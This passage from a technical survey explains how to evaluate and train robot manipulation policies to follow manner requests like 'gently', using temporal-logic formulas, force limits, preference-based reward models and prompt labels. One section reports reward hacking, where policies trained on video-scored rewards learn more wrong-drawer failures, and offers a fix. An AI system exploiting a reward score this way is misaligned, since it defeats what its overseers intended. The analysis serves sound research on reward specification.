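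Average applied force includes the object's weight, so a low score is meaningful only when compared with that weight. All four measures fail if the robot lets go of the tomato at the rim of the bowl, because the tomato hits the bottom when the fingers no longer touch it and the fingertip sensors don't register the impact. To rule out such a drop, a check has to cover the order of events as well as the size of the forces.

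### Writing the request as a formula

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a language for requirements about quantities that change over time. Such a quantity is a signal, for example the grip force f(t). As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains, the basic building block is a function of the signal together with a threshold. For "the grip force is below 8 N", the function is 8 − f(t), and the requirement holds whenever it is at least zero. (At exactly 8 N it counts as just met.)

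That covers a single moment. Temporal operators extend it over a window of time, and the three most useful are "always" (written G, for globally), "eventually" (F, for finally) and "until" (U). "The grip force always stays below 8 N", over the five seconds of the trace, becomes

G_[0,5] (8 − f(t) ≥ 0)

Each formula is true or false of a recorded motion and also has a robustness value, a signed number that gives the margin by which the motion meets or breaks the requirement. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rules. For a threshold, the value is the function itself, here 8 N minus the measured force, so a reading of 4 N gives +4 N and a reading of 20 N gives −12 N. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, because a single violation breaks the requirement. The robustness value of the trace is therefore −12 N, which means the attempt failed and was 12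 N over the limit at its worst moment.

| Check against 8 N | Five readings at 20 N | One reading at 20 N |
|---|---|---|
| Average grip force | 4.8 N, passes | 4.16 N, passes |
| Peak grip force | 20 N, fails | 7.2 N, passes |
| Robustness of "always below 8 N" | −12 N, fails | −12 N, fails |

The formula detects the single pinch that both averages miss. However, the score depends only on the worst reading, so one reading at 20 N and a hundred readings at 20 N both score −12, and a single faulty sensor reading can fail an otherwise perfect attempt.

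"Eventually" expresses the goal of the task, and its robustness value is the largest margin in the window, since one good moment is enough. The goal needs a signal for being inside the bowl. Luo and colleagues describe one for round objects that starts from the container's radius R, the object's radius r, the distance d between their centres and a safety margin δ:

(R − δ) − (d + r)

For a bowl of radius 12 cm, a tomato of radius 3.5 cm lying 4 cm off centre and a margin of 1 cm, the value is (12 − 1) − (4 + 3.5) = 3.5 cm. The tomato could lie 3.5 cm further out and still count as inside.

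Requiring the goal to hold at only one moment may be too weak a test. Benchmarks usually stop as soon as the goal holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), using *SPECOLA*, a tool for checking simulated robots against such formulas, took 47 successful attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, at putting two mugs on two plates. They let the policy continue for one more second, and the goal held throughout that second in only 16 of the 47. In one attempt, the gripper was still holding the mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it again by 26.5 mm. Nesting the operators fixes this. For example, F_[0,10] G_[0,1] (tomato inside bowl) means that at some point in the first ten seconds the tomato is in the bowl and stays there for a second.

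"Until" covers the order of events, including the drop that the force measures could not register. If h(t) is the height of the tomato above the bottom of the bowl in centimetres, the requirement to hold the fruit until it has almost landed is

(f(t) ≥ 2.4) U_[0,10] (h(t) ≤ 0.5)

where the clock starts once the fingers have a firm hold. The 2.4 N is the grip force needed to keep the tomato from slipping. A robot that lets go at the rim breaks this formula, because its grip force falls to zero while the tomato is still several centimetres up. "Until" is also the most basic of the three operators. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ", and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

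Joining requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their robustness values, so the result can depend on the units when one is in newtons and the other in centimetres. If an attempt has 4 N to spare on grip and 3.5 cm to spare on position, the smaller value is the position. In millimetres, the position margin is 35, and the smaller value is the grip. An engineer can divide each margin by a typical size for that quantity, or report the margins separately. Mensah and Kress-Gazit report them separately for a task of stacking three bowls, where the benchmark gave two of π0.5's failures the same 15 points out of 100. The separate values showed that in one attempt the robot had stacked the bowls but not returned its arms to the start, and in the other the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

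A program that runs alongside the robot has no data about future steps, so SPECOLA replaces the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" with their backward-looking versions, "historically", "once" and "since". Evaluating the formulas took about half a millisecond per step in its simulated tests, which is fast enough for constant use, including in systems that check a motion before the arm makes it.

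Someone still has to write the formula, and Luo and colleagues train language models to do this from ordinary instructions. The model first produces a tree of operators and conditions, which a fixed program then turns into a formula with correct syntax. The conditions are geometric, such as "above", "touching" or "inside". They can express "Put the tomato in the bowl", but "gently" would need a force signal and a number like 8 N, and neither is in the sentence.

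### Where the threshold comes from

The force limit can come from an existing specification. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took 140 N from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and applied it to a simulated task of turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT completed 49 of 50 attempts but exceeded the limit in 42 of those, and π0.5 completed all 50 but exceeded it in 47. Each time, this happened while one of the robot's fingers was pressing the stove button.

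The gap between success and compliance is large, but its meaning is less clear. The 140 N limit exists to protect people, and here it applied to a button. It would not protect a tomato, since the fruits in the compression tests described earlier all ruptured well below 140 N. A published limit has the advantage that nobody chose it to make a particular robot look good, but it is relevant to another object only if the harm is similar.

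The fixed limit also treated a momentary bump and a long press alike. Mensah and Kress-Gazit therefore wrote a rule with two parts, under which the force must stay below 280 N and any force above 140 N must fall back below it within half a second. Only 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 12 of π0.5's broke this rule, mostly through sustained presses. A version for the tomato might be

G_[0,5] ( f(t) < 16 and F_[0,0.5] (f(t) < 8) )

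The illustrative trace still fails, now by 4 N, because its pinch reaches 20 N. A quarter-second pinch at 14 N would pass. The logic can't show whether a ripe tomato can withstand that pinch. Someone would have to test it by pressing real tomatoes.

Another approach sets cut-offs from recorded motions. Li and colleagues compute a raw score for each attempt, such as its speed, and convert it to one of four labels (0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1). They set the boundaries between labels using statistics from their recorded trajectories, then have people inspect the results. This method doesn't require a theory of what damages an object, and it works for preferences that have no physical limit, such as "speed up". But the scale is relative. If every operator gripped the tomato with between 15 and 30 N, the lightest quarter of the recordings would be labeled "gentle" and might still bruise the fruit.

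*Assistax*, a set of simulated care tasks such as scratching an itch or washing an arm, uses a preferred range instead of a single limit. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, give the robot a reward at each step for keeping its contact force and speed within ranges that a simulated person likes. By default these are 1.5 to 3.5 N and 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second. Inside the range the reward is 1. Outside it, the reward for a value x is

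exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. For the default force range, c is 2.5 N and w is 1 N. The reward is 1 at 3.5 N, drops to about 0.61 just above that, and is about 0.14 at 4.5 N. It also falls when the force is too low, which makes sense for scratching, where a touch that is too light does nothing.

The third preference concerns the number of contacts. After the first touch, the robot receives a small penalty each time the contact force rises above 0.1 N, which discourages poking. Each of the three preferences has a weight that reflects how much the simulated person cares about it. The weights divide a fixed total, 40 to 50% of the largest reward the robot can earn in a step, so the preferences can't outweigh the task even when the person cares strongly about all three. Hinckeldey and colleagues draw the ranges and weights at random to create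 a population of simulated people with different tastes.

A range with a weighted reward suits a soft preference well but protects poorly against damage. If the preferred range for the tomato is 3 to 7 N, the formula gives a reward of 1 for each of the 95 readings at 4 N in the illustrative trace and almost nothing for the five at 20 N. The robot therefore receives 95% of the available force reward, and it would receive about the same if it had pinched the tomato at 200 N instead of 20 N.

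### Scoring the task and the preference together

Once a threshold is set, each attempt has two results, one for the task and one for the preference. Many evaluations report these as two separate averages, which don't show how often the robot achieved both in the same attempt. Suppose that in ten attempts the tomato reaches the bowl eight times and the grip stays below 8 N six times. The robot may have done what the user asked six times, or only four if both failed attempts were among those with a light grip.

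Measuring force alone can be misleading because failed attempts often apply little force. A robot that never touches a tomato, for example, exerts no force on it. One version of Wu and colleagues' model, without touch sensing, failed every attempt and recorded an average grip force of 0.0 N, the lowest in the comparison.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the preference only when the task succeeds. Over N attempts, their preference satisfaction score is

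SA = (1/N) Σ I_n · d_n

where I_n is 1 if attempt n reached the goal and 0 if it did not, and d_n is its label from 0 to 1. A robot that does nothing scores zero. When they gave π0.5 instructions with preferences about motion, without any training on preferences, it completed 97.5% of the tasks and scored 24.4% for satisfaction.

Different behavior can produce the same joint score. The 24.4% joint score is a quarter of the 97.5% success rate, which could mean that every successful attempt earned a preference label of 1/4, or that a quarter of them were perfect and the rest ignored the preference. A low joint score also doesn't show whether the robot failed the task or completed it roughly. It is safest to report the success rate, the preference score among successes, and the joint score.

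On the stove task, the joint figure depends heavily on the rule for acceptable force. Under the simple 140 N limit, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts and π0.5 in 3. Under the two-part rule, the order reverses, with 34 successes for OpenVLA-OFT and 38 for π0.5. The differences between the models are small enough to be chance, but a reader who saw only one comparison could easily conclude that one model was better.

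### What the sensors can observe

Almost all of these numbers come from simulators, where a program can read any force or position exactly. Hinckeldey and colleagues sort their robot's inputs by source. The robot's own sensors supply its joint angles, joint speeds and gripper position, and a touch sensor supplies the contact force. The simulator supplies the person's posture and the distance from the gripper to its target, which a real robot would have to estimate. Mensah and Kress-Gazit add that physical sensors deliver readings at different times and with different delays. A formula that combines grip force with the height of the tomato might then use the current force with a slightly older height.

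Touch sensors in the fingertips are the most direct way to measure grip. The type that Wu and colleagues simulate has a soft surface with an 11-by-9 grid of markers that shift when something presses or drags on it. A program can use these shifts to estimate the squeeze and the sideways pull, including the start of a slip. But the sensor covers only the fingertip pads, so it may not detect the side of the gripper striking the bowl, or the tomato landing after the fingers have opened.

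Torque sensors in the arm's joints respond to pushes anywhere further along the arm, so they can detect a knock that fingertip sensors miss. Like a force sensor at the wrist, they can miss a crushing grip. They are also coarse. In one example, Mensah and Kress-Gazit limit the torque commands at the wrist to 12 newton-metres. With the fingertips 10 cm from the joint, that corresponds to a push of 120 N, far more than a tomato can withstand. The force that results can also differ from what the controller commanded.

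Unlike the other sensors, cameras can show whether the tomato is in the bowl, how far it fell, which way up it landed and whether anything else moved. They don't measure force, although a visible dent is a clue, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. None of these sensors detects a bruise that appears two days later.

The sampling rate limits all of these measures. At 20 readings a second, a sharp knock lasting 10 milliseconds can fall in the 50-millisecond gap between readings. The robustness value for "always below 8 N" could then be positive even if the knock exceeded 8 N, because it is calculated only from the recorded readings.

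### When the number is met and the wish is not

Even with perfect readings, the 8 N limit is an imperfect measure of what the user wanted, which was an undamaged tomato and a careful manner. An overripe tomato may bruise at 6 N. A 7 N grip is less likely to damage the skin when spread over two soft pads than when applied with the edge of a finger, since the smaller area raises the pressure. A robot could also keep its grip at a steady 4 N while swinging the fruit past someone's face, which few people would describe as gentle.

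Measures of smooth motion can give good scores to a policy that barely moves. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, Mai and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 44.3% of attempts and failed while barely moving in another 53.0%, which made its motion scores look good. They conclude that such scores are most informative when the policies being compared have high or similar success rates. The problem matters more when a measure becomes a training target, because a policy rewarded for low force or low jerk can gain reward by doing less.

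One way to test a measure is to compare it with people's judgements. Valle and colleagues did this for their 908 attempts using rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure ranks the attempts as the raters do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Their most consistent quality measure was how unsteadily the gripper's speed changed. For picking up, its correlation with the ratings was 0.70 for π0 and 0.56 for SpatialVLA. For moving one object near another, it was 0.42 for SpatialVLA and only 0.07 for OpenVLA, the third model, so a measure that works for one task and policy can be nearly useless for another.

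Part of the reason was that no motion measure recorded the object's orientation. In the moving task, the raters gave some attempts a low score because the object had ended up facing a different way or lying on its side. When Valle and colleagues removed those attempts, the correlation for π0 rose from 0.38 to 0.48. They note, for example, that a robot can carry an open bottle of water along a perfectly smooth path and still spill it.

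## How human comparisons become a score for careful behaviour

An engineer who sees the robot spill the water can add a penalty for tilting the bottle. But "carefully" covers many such details, and the engineer would have to anticipate each one, find a sensor for it and decide how much it matters compared with the rest. Most people couldn't specify all this, but they can watch two attempts at putting a tomato in a bowl and say which was more careful. Researchers use these judgements to train a reward model, a program that gives any attempt a score, and then train the policy to score higher.

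### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each attempt has a score r, and that a larger gap between two scores makes people's choice more predictable:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If attempt A scores 2 and attempt B scores 1 (invented numbers), the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

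A network takes a recording and outputs a score, which is arbitrary at first and which training adjusts to fit the annotators' choices. For each comparison, a program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The program adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which raises the preferred attempt's score and lowers the other's. The change is larger when the choice was unexpected. If annotators pick A over B in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

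The predictions depend only on the gap between two attempts' scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. A learned score therefore has no pass mark, unlike a robustness value, whose sign shows whether a motion passed. Attempt A can score well above attempt B even if both bruised the tomato.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to train policies from people's choices between short clips. Annotators typically choose only which attempt is better overall, and sometimes neither is clearly better. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Annotators could reasonably choose either, so their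 labels are noisy.

In Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator watches videos of two complete attempts side by side and types in the qualities they care about, such as "speed" or "hygiene". For each of these qualities, called axes, the annotator marks which attempt was better or that the two were equal.

The researchers then train one vision-language model as the reward model for all the axes. It receives images from the attempt and a question asking for the score on a named axis. At each sampled moment, it outputs a number based on the images up to that point, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's score on that axis. The researchers train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the axes. Because the axis is named in ordinary text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same request.

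Next, the reward model scores every recording on a chosen set of axes. The researchers rescale the scores so that the average recording gets 0 and one standard deviation counts as 1. They add each recording's scores to its instruction and fine-tune π0.5 on all the recordings, good and bad, so it learns which movements go with which scores. At run time, someone writes the desired scores into the prompt. In the running example, with the prompt "put the tomato in the bowl, carefulness: 2.0", the robot should aim for a motion two standard deviations more careful than the average recording.

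The researchers can also collect new attempts from the trained policy, have people compare those, and repeat the process. In a shorts-folding task, annotators first judged whether each fold had happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they began judging wrinkles and alignment.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four real tasks, with 20 attempts per task for each method. The table compares its success rates with those of two alternatives. One imitates the original demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts. The other uses the same training method, but annotators judge only overall quality.

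| Real task | Imitating successes | One overall preference | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and 37%. The researchers collected roughly as many judgements for the overall-preference version, so a larger number of labels doesn't explain the gain. Annotators also produced the freeform labels about 1.85 times as fast, since each viewing of a pair of videos yielded several labels.

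The two simulated tasks gave mixed results. When a robot had to put two objects in the right boxes in the right order without dropping them, freeform preferences reached 84% and overall preferences 79%, a difference within the margin of error. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The recordings included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, yet the trained policy learned to place the nut quickly on the right, averaging 253 steps against 334 for the next fastest method. If manner carries over between targets, a robot that learned a light touch on eggs might also use it on a tomato, although the experiments did not test this.

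Changing one score in the prompt could also redirect the robot. In the cube task, asking for a high score on "orange bowl" sent the cube to that bowl, which accounts for the 81% in the table. In simulation, the requested scores determined which peg the same policy put the nut on every time. These tests changed where an object went, but none measured the effect of changing only the carefulness score. The example prompt for setting the table has axes for the placement of each item and the formality of the setting, but none for carefulness.

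Annotators also had less freedom than the method's name suggests. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for three of the four real tasks. In the fourth, plating toast, annotators used 41 different labels across 295 compared pairs, and the final policy used five axes.

### Rating a peel

A person can also rate each attempt on a scale instead of comparing attempts. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings for a robot arm that peels fruit and vegetables. The arm has to press hard enough to keep the blade under the skin, but not so hard that it cuts deep into the flesh. An operator steered the arm through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, while a sensor between the arm and the knife recorded the forces.

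One expert then labelled the recordings in two ways. About twice a second, the expert put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories, and each whole stroke also received a rating from 0 to 9 for its length, smoothness and defects. Fixed tables convert both labels to values between 0 and 1, which the researchers combine as

r = α · thickness + (1 − α) · rating

The weight α on thickness is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. A slightly thick section of apple peel has a thickness value of 0.8. If the stroke was rated 8 out of 9, which converts to 0.9, that section's reward is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.815. The same labels on a potato give only 0.6, because slightly thick potato peel has a thickness value of 0.5. When the thickness value is below 0.1, the reward is just that value, so a high rating can't make up for a cut that is far too deep.

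A reward model learned to predict these rewards. On recordings it had not seen, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels. The researchers then kept the original policy fixed and trained a small network to correct its movements, giving more weight to recorded steps with higher rewards. Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. The average rating rose from 3.8 to 7.1 for apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 for potatoes.

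Each of those percentages comes from only five trials, so the rise on potatoes is one extra success. Success means a rating above 3 on the same scale that the researchers used in training, so the test shows that the robot learned this rubric, but other cooks might prefer a different peel. Training seemed to need both kinds of label. On apples, training on thickness alone gave 40% success and training on the ratings alone gave none, both worse than no extra training.

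Peeling suits human judgement because the knife's force leaves a visible result. An expert can immediately see that a cut went too deep, because the peel is thick. An annotator rating a squeezed tomato in the bowl has much less evidence, because the bruise may not show yet.

### Having a language model write the score

Comparisons and ratings both require many labels. A language model can instead turn one spoken or written comment into a reward function, written as a short program. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 116 comments about simulated robot arms. In one example, a person watches the robot push a ball and says, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The resulting code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 0.02.

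The system first has a language model rewrite the person's comment so that it makes sense on its own. For example, the model turns "No, get it to the center" into a full sentence about the ball and the target, and keeps an earlier request for the arm to start further back. The model then divides the task into stages, and a second model writes the reward code for them. The system produces several versions of the code and trains a policy on each in simulation. The person watches the results, picks a favourite, and can then comment again.

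Srivastava and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86%. The success rate measures how often a policy met the goal written in its own reward code, which may differ from what the person asked for. The satisfaction figure is the share of comments after which the person was happier with the robot than before, not how satisfied people were. People chose the best of several videos, which raises this figure.

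Success rates sometimes didn't match people's preferences. When a comment had unusual wording, the system sometimes left out most of it and returned nearly the same code as before. The new policy then often succeeded at the old task. In another case, someone asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of lifting it. The person's favourite video showed a gentle but ineffective push by a policy with a success rate of zero, while the policies with high success rates picked up the ball.

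An engineer can read the code and change 0.02 to 0.05. But the person never said 0.02, so the limit may not be what they had in mind. *ROSETTA*'s real-robot test covered four sequences of requests about how to arrange three cubes, so it gives no evidence about gentleness. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that a coded reward can be precise and still wrong if the available variables leave out something important about the task. If the simulator doesn't provide fingertip force, the language model can't write a useful penalty for squeezing.

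### One model for everyone or one for each user

People disagree about what is gentle, but each score so far has stood for one idea of good behaviour. Suppose that 7 out of 10 users prefer a quick, firm transfer of the tomato, and 3 prefer a slow, light one. If a single score is fitted to everyone's comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the firm transfer's score exceeds the light one's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximises this score will use the firm transfer for all ten people.

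That is the main argument for giving each user a separate reward model. The arguments for a shared model are practical. A single user provides few labels, some of them mistaken, so a model trained on them alone is unreliable. Someone also has to check every policy before people use it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, which in the United States require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating these steps for thousands of personal policies would be very expensive.

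PREC sorts users into a small number of groups, with one reward model and one policy for each. Users label short recordings as good or bad. The program calculates how probable each user's labels are under each group's reward model and assigns the user to the group whose model fits best. If one model gives a user's three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.504. If another gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.12, so the user joins the first group (assuming the groups are equally likely beforehand). The program then retrains each reward model, mostly on its own members' labels but with a small weight on everyone else's, so that the model for a group with few members doesn't overfit. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing.

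Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users who each labelled 50 or 100 recordings of simulated walking robots. They measured users' average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. With three or five groups, PREC scored highest on all three measures in all four environments, ahead of both the shared and the individual models. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

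The advantage over individual models depends on labels being scarce, and someone who uses a kitchen robot every day might eventually supply enough to train a personal model. The simulated users may also have been easier to group than real people, because each one's taste was a weighted mix of the same three features, such as stable posture and energy efficiency. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method for choosing which comparisons to request, under the assumption that all annotators share a single taste. On two tasks with crowd-sourced labels, the method did much worse than random selection, and the paper suggests that mixed preferences among the annotators were the likely reason.

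Grouping also can't set the limits that protect the tomato, because the force that bruises the fruit doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### Noisy labels and invisible forces

People also make mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human comparisons of a simulated hand handling a pen against the reward programmed into the task. The choices contradicted that reward 55% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, while random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time. Some annotators may have been judging a quality that the reward leaves out, but a policy trained on their choices would still do badly at the programmed task.

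Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelling errors shrink the score gap between two attempts and can even reverse it. Suppose people who see clearly would pick the gentler attempt 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 28% of the labels flip at random, the gentler attempt wins only 68% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to about 0.7. If 50% flip, the gap disappears, and if 60% flip, the rougher attempt gets the higher score. More labels of the same quality only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

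Better labels might improve the score. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), annotators can add a reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", which helps the model identify the feature that mattered. Another approach is to trust the score less where annotators' judgments vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does this by reducing the reward in those cases during training.

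Neither remedy helps much if the annotators can't see the difference. In Freeform Preference Learning, both the annotators and the reward model work from video, which shows little of how hard the fingers squeeze. An annotator asked which grip was gentler may mark the two as equal, guess, or go by something visible such as speed. If annotators go by speed, their labels would be consistent and the reward model would predict them well, but its "gentleness" score would measure slowness.

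Video contains some information about force. *EgoTac* (2026) trained a model on 5.7 million pairs of images and touch readings to estimate touch from video of human hands. Its average force error was below 0.06 N on data like its training set. On unfamiliar data, the reported tests cover only whether contact occurs and how touch rises and falls, but checking a limit of 8 N requires an accurate estimate of the force itself. A robot's rigid fingers may also give fewer visual clues than a human hand.

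A reward model could instead take touch readings as input. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings from fingertip sensors, and it raised a real robot's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. But their model predicts progress through the task, and divides each sequence of readings by its largest value. This helps the model work with new objects but removes the absolute size of the force, so a grip that rises to 4 N and one that rises to 8 N in the same pattern would give the model identical input.

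For gentleness, it makes more sense to measure force directly and leave the other qualities to human judgement. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) does something close to this for a robot that helps people dress. Its reward is a score learned from comparisons plus 0.1 times a penalty that grows with the square of the contact force. The comparisons came from a vision-language model or a simple timing rule, not from human annotators. Because the two parts are added, a high enough score could still outweigh the penalty for a hard push. Lin and colleagues' rule for deep cuts avoids that problem, and a tomato robot could use a similar rule for grip force.

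### When the policy exploits the score

A reward model can be accurate on existing recordings and still teach bad behaviour, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever scores well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack* with a robot told to open the middle one of several drawers. They fine-tuned its policy using scores from *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model that judges attempts from video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's true record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

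Success and bad failures also rose together on a real arm, where each version of the policy had 120 trials. Training with *Robometer* raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. A second reward model, from *RoboReward* (2026), had a similar effect in simulation, although *RoboReward* reported that it raised a real robot's success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%.

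Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

old frequency × exp(score / β)

where β sets how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, even if it isn't the best. Most failed attempts barely moved a drawer and scored low, so opening the wrong one looked like progress.

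Training with this formula can make the robot damage more tomatoes even as its success rate rises. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, the robot places the tomato gently in 20, places it after squeezing too hard in 20, and never gets it into the bowl in 60. A video-based score gives 0.9 to both kinds of placement, because they look the same, and 0.1 to the failures. With β = 0.8, training raises the gentle and crushing placements to about 32 in 100 each, so task success rises from 40% to 64%.

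The researchers found a fix for the drawer problem that needs no new labels. They re-rendered the video of each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on scores from these edited videos raised success about as much as training on the true completion signal, with no clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. No equivalent edit exists for a crushing grip, because the squeeze was never visible in the video.

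Their check before training would still work if the robot has force sensors. An engineer runs the untrained policy many times, groups the attempts by what happened, and compares each group's average score with the average of the attempts it could replace. Luo, Xu and colleagues report that this predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they tried it. With the tomato, the engineer would separate the placements that exceeded 8 N from the rest. If the placements above 8 N score higher than the average attempt, training on that score will probably make them more common.

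## How a robot policy is trained to follow stated preferences

A policy can also learn careful behaviour without a score, by imitating demonstrations of it. Operators record a task done in several ways, someone adds the manner to each recording's instruction, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions that go with each wording. Reward-based training can also take the wording into account. For example, *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) converts "carefully" into weights on efficiency and safety.

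The wording helps the policy predict differences between recordings that it couldn't otherwise predict. Suppose an operator grips the tomato with 4 N in half of the recordings and 12 N in the rest (invented numbers), and every instruction is "put the tomato in the bowl". The scene looks the same each time the fingers are about to close. A policy trained to minimise its average squared error will learn to grip with 8 N, which the operator never used. Many newer policies sample from the range of actions they have seen, so they would grip with about 4 N on some attempts and 12 N on others, whatever the user asked for. If "gently" appears only in the instructions for the 4 N recordings, the policy can reduce its error by using the word, so it learns to connect "gently" with the lighter grip.

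For this to work, the recordings have to include gentle motions, and the words have to match them.

### Describing how each demonstration was done

Most robot datasets don't describe how the robot performs each task, so several groups have added such descriptions to existing recordings. In FineVLA, Hu and colleagues trained policies on different mixtures of long descriptions they had added and the original short instructions. They then tested the policies on a real two-armed robot, mostly with pairs of commands that differed in one detail, such as grasping an object from above or from the side. An even mixture scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for short instructions alone and 54.4 for long descriptions alone. It also reduced the share of attempts that violated the instruction from 34% to 12%.

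Hu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns the goal from the short instructions and how to carry it out from the long ones. Long instructions are also unlike what people say to a robot.

*How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeMiAn, a system that automates caption writing. A vision-language model looks at up to ten frames from each segment of a recording and writes a one- or two-sentence caption on each of four aspects: the motion, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm and the purpose of the step. Each caption costs about a tenth of a US cent. Because the most useful aspect varied by task, the researchers also trained a small language model, the instructor, to write a suitable caption at run time from the camera images and the user's command. This raised average task success from 44% to 49%.

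That result doesn't show whether the robot followed requests about how to do a task. The instructor learned mainly from the kinds of captions that had produced the most successes on each task. If captions about careful handling made the robot fail more often, this training would teach the instructor to avoid them.

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, adds ratings to the prompt as well as descriptions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, label each recording with its length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, and a quality score from 1 to 5. A third label marks whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment. A prompt for peeling vegetables might therefore include "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." During training, a program leaves all three labels out of 15% of examples so that the policy also works without them.

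These labels let the policy learn from poor demonstrations without copying their faults. The researchers trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the demonstrations, with and without the labels. Adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the policy worse without labels, but performance kept improving as the dataset grew when labels were included. If this also holds for gentleness, engineers could keep recordings in which the operator squeezed too hard, provided they labeled the excessive force.

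π0.7 can also exaggerate the effect of a label through a method called classifier-free guidance. While generating a movement, the program makes one prediction with the label and one without it, and pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. In a simplified case, the resulting action is

a_label + β · (a_label − a_none)

Suppose a policy would grip the tomato with 8 N without a label and 6 N with the label "gentle". Ai and colleagues used values of β from 1.3 to 2.2. The lowest gives a grip of 3.4 N, but the highest gives 1.6 N, which is less than the 2.4 N needed to hold the tomato, so the tomato falls. Exaggerating a label can therefore produce a motion unlike any the operators demonstrated.

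The forces in that example are invented. Force is not among π0.7's labels, FineVLA's ten headings or DeMiAn's four aspects, although Wu and colleagues' Tabero does provide force-labelled data. π0.7's speed label could be used to request a slower transfer, but the experiments set it to a fast value for each task and always specified the highest quality and no mistakes. Because these settings were chosen to get the best performance, the results provide little evidence of how well a user could request a different manner.

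### A benchmark for stated preferences

LIBERO-PeRM tests directly whether policies follow such requests. Each of its 312 simulated tasks pairs a household job in a particular layout with a preference or, for comparison, with none. The prompt states the job and the preference in separate, labelled fields. Li and colleagues wrote 37 preferences of three types.

| Type | Number | Examples | How the benchmark checks it |
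|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 8 | "Slow down", "move higher" | Calculations from the robot's path |
| Skill | 14 | "Pick by handle", "push instead of pick-and-put" | Key points on the path, and a vision-language model's judgement of images |
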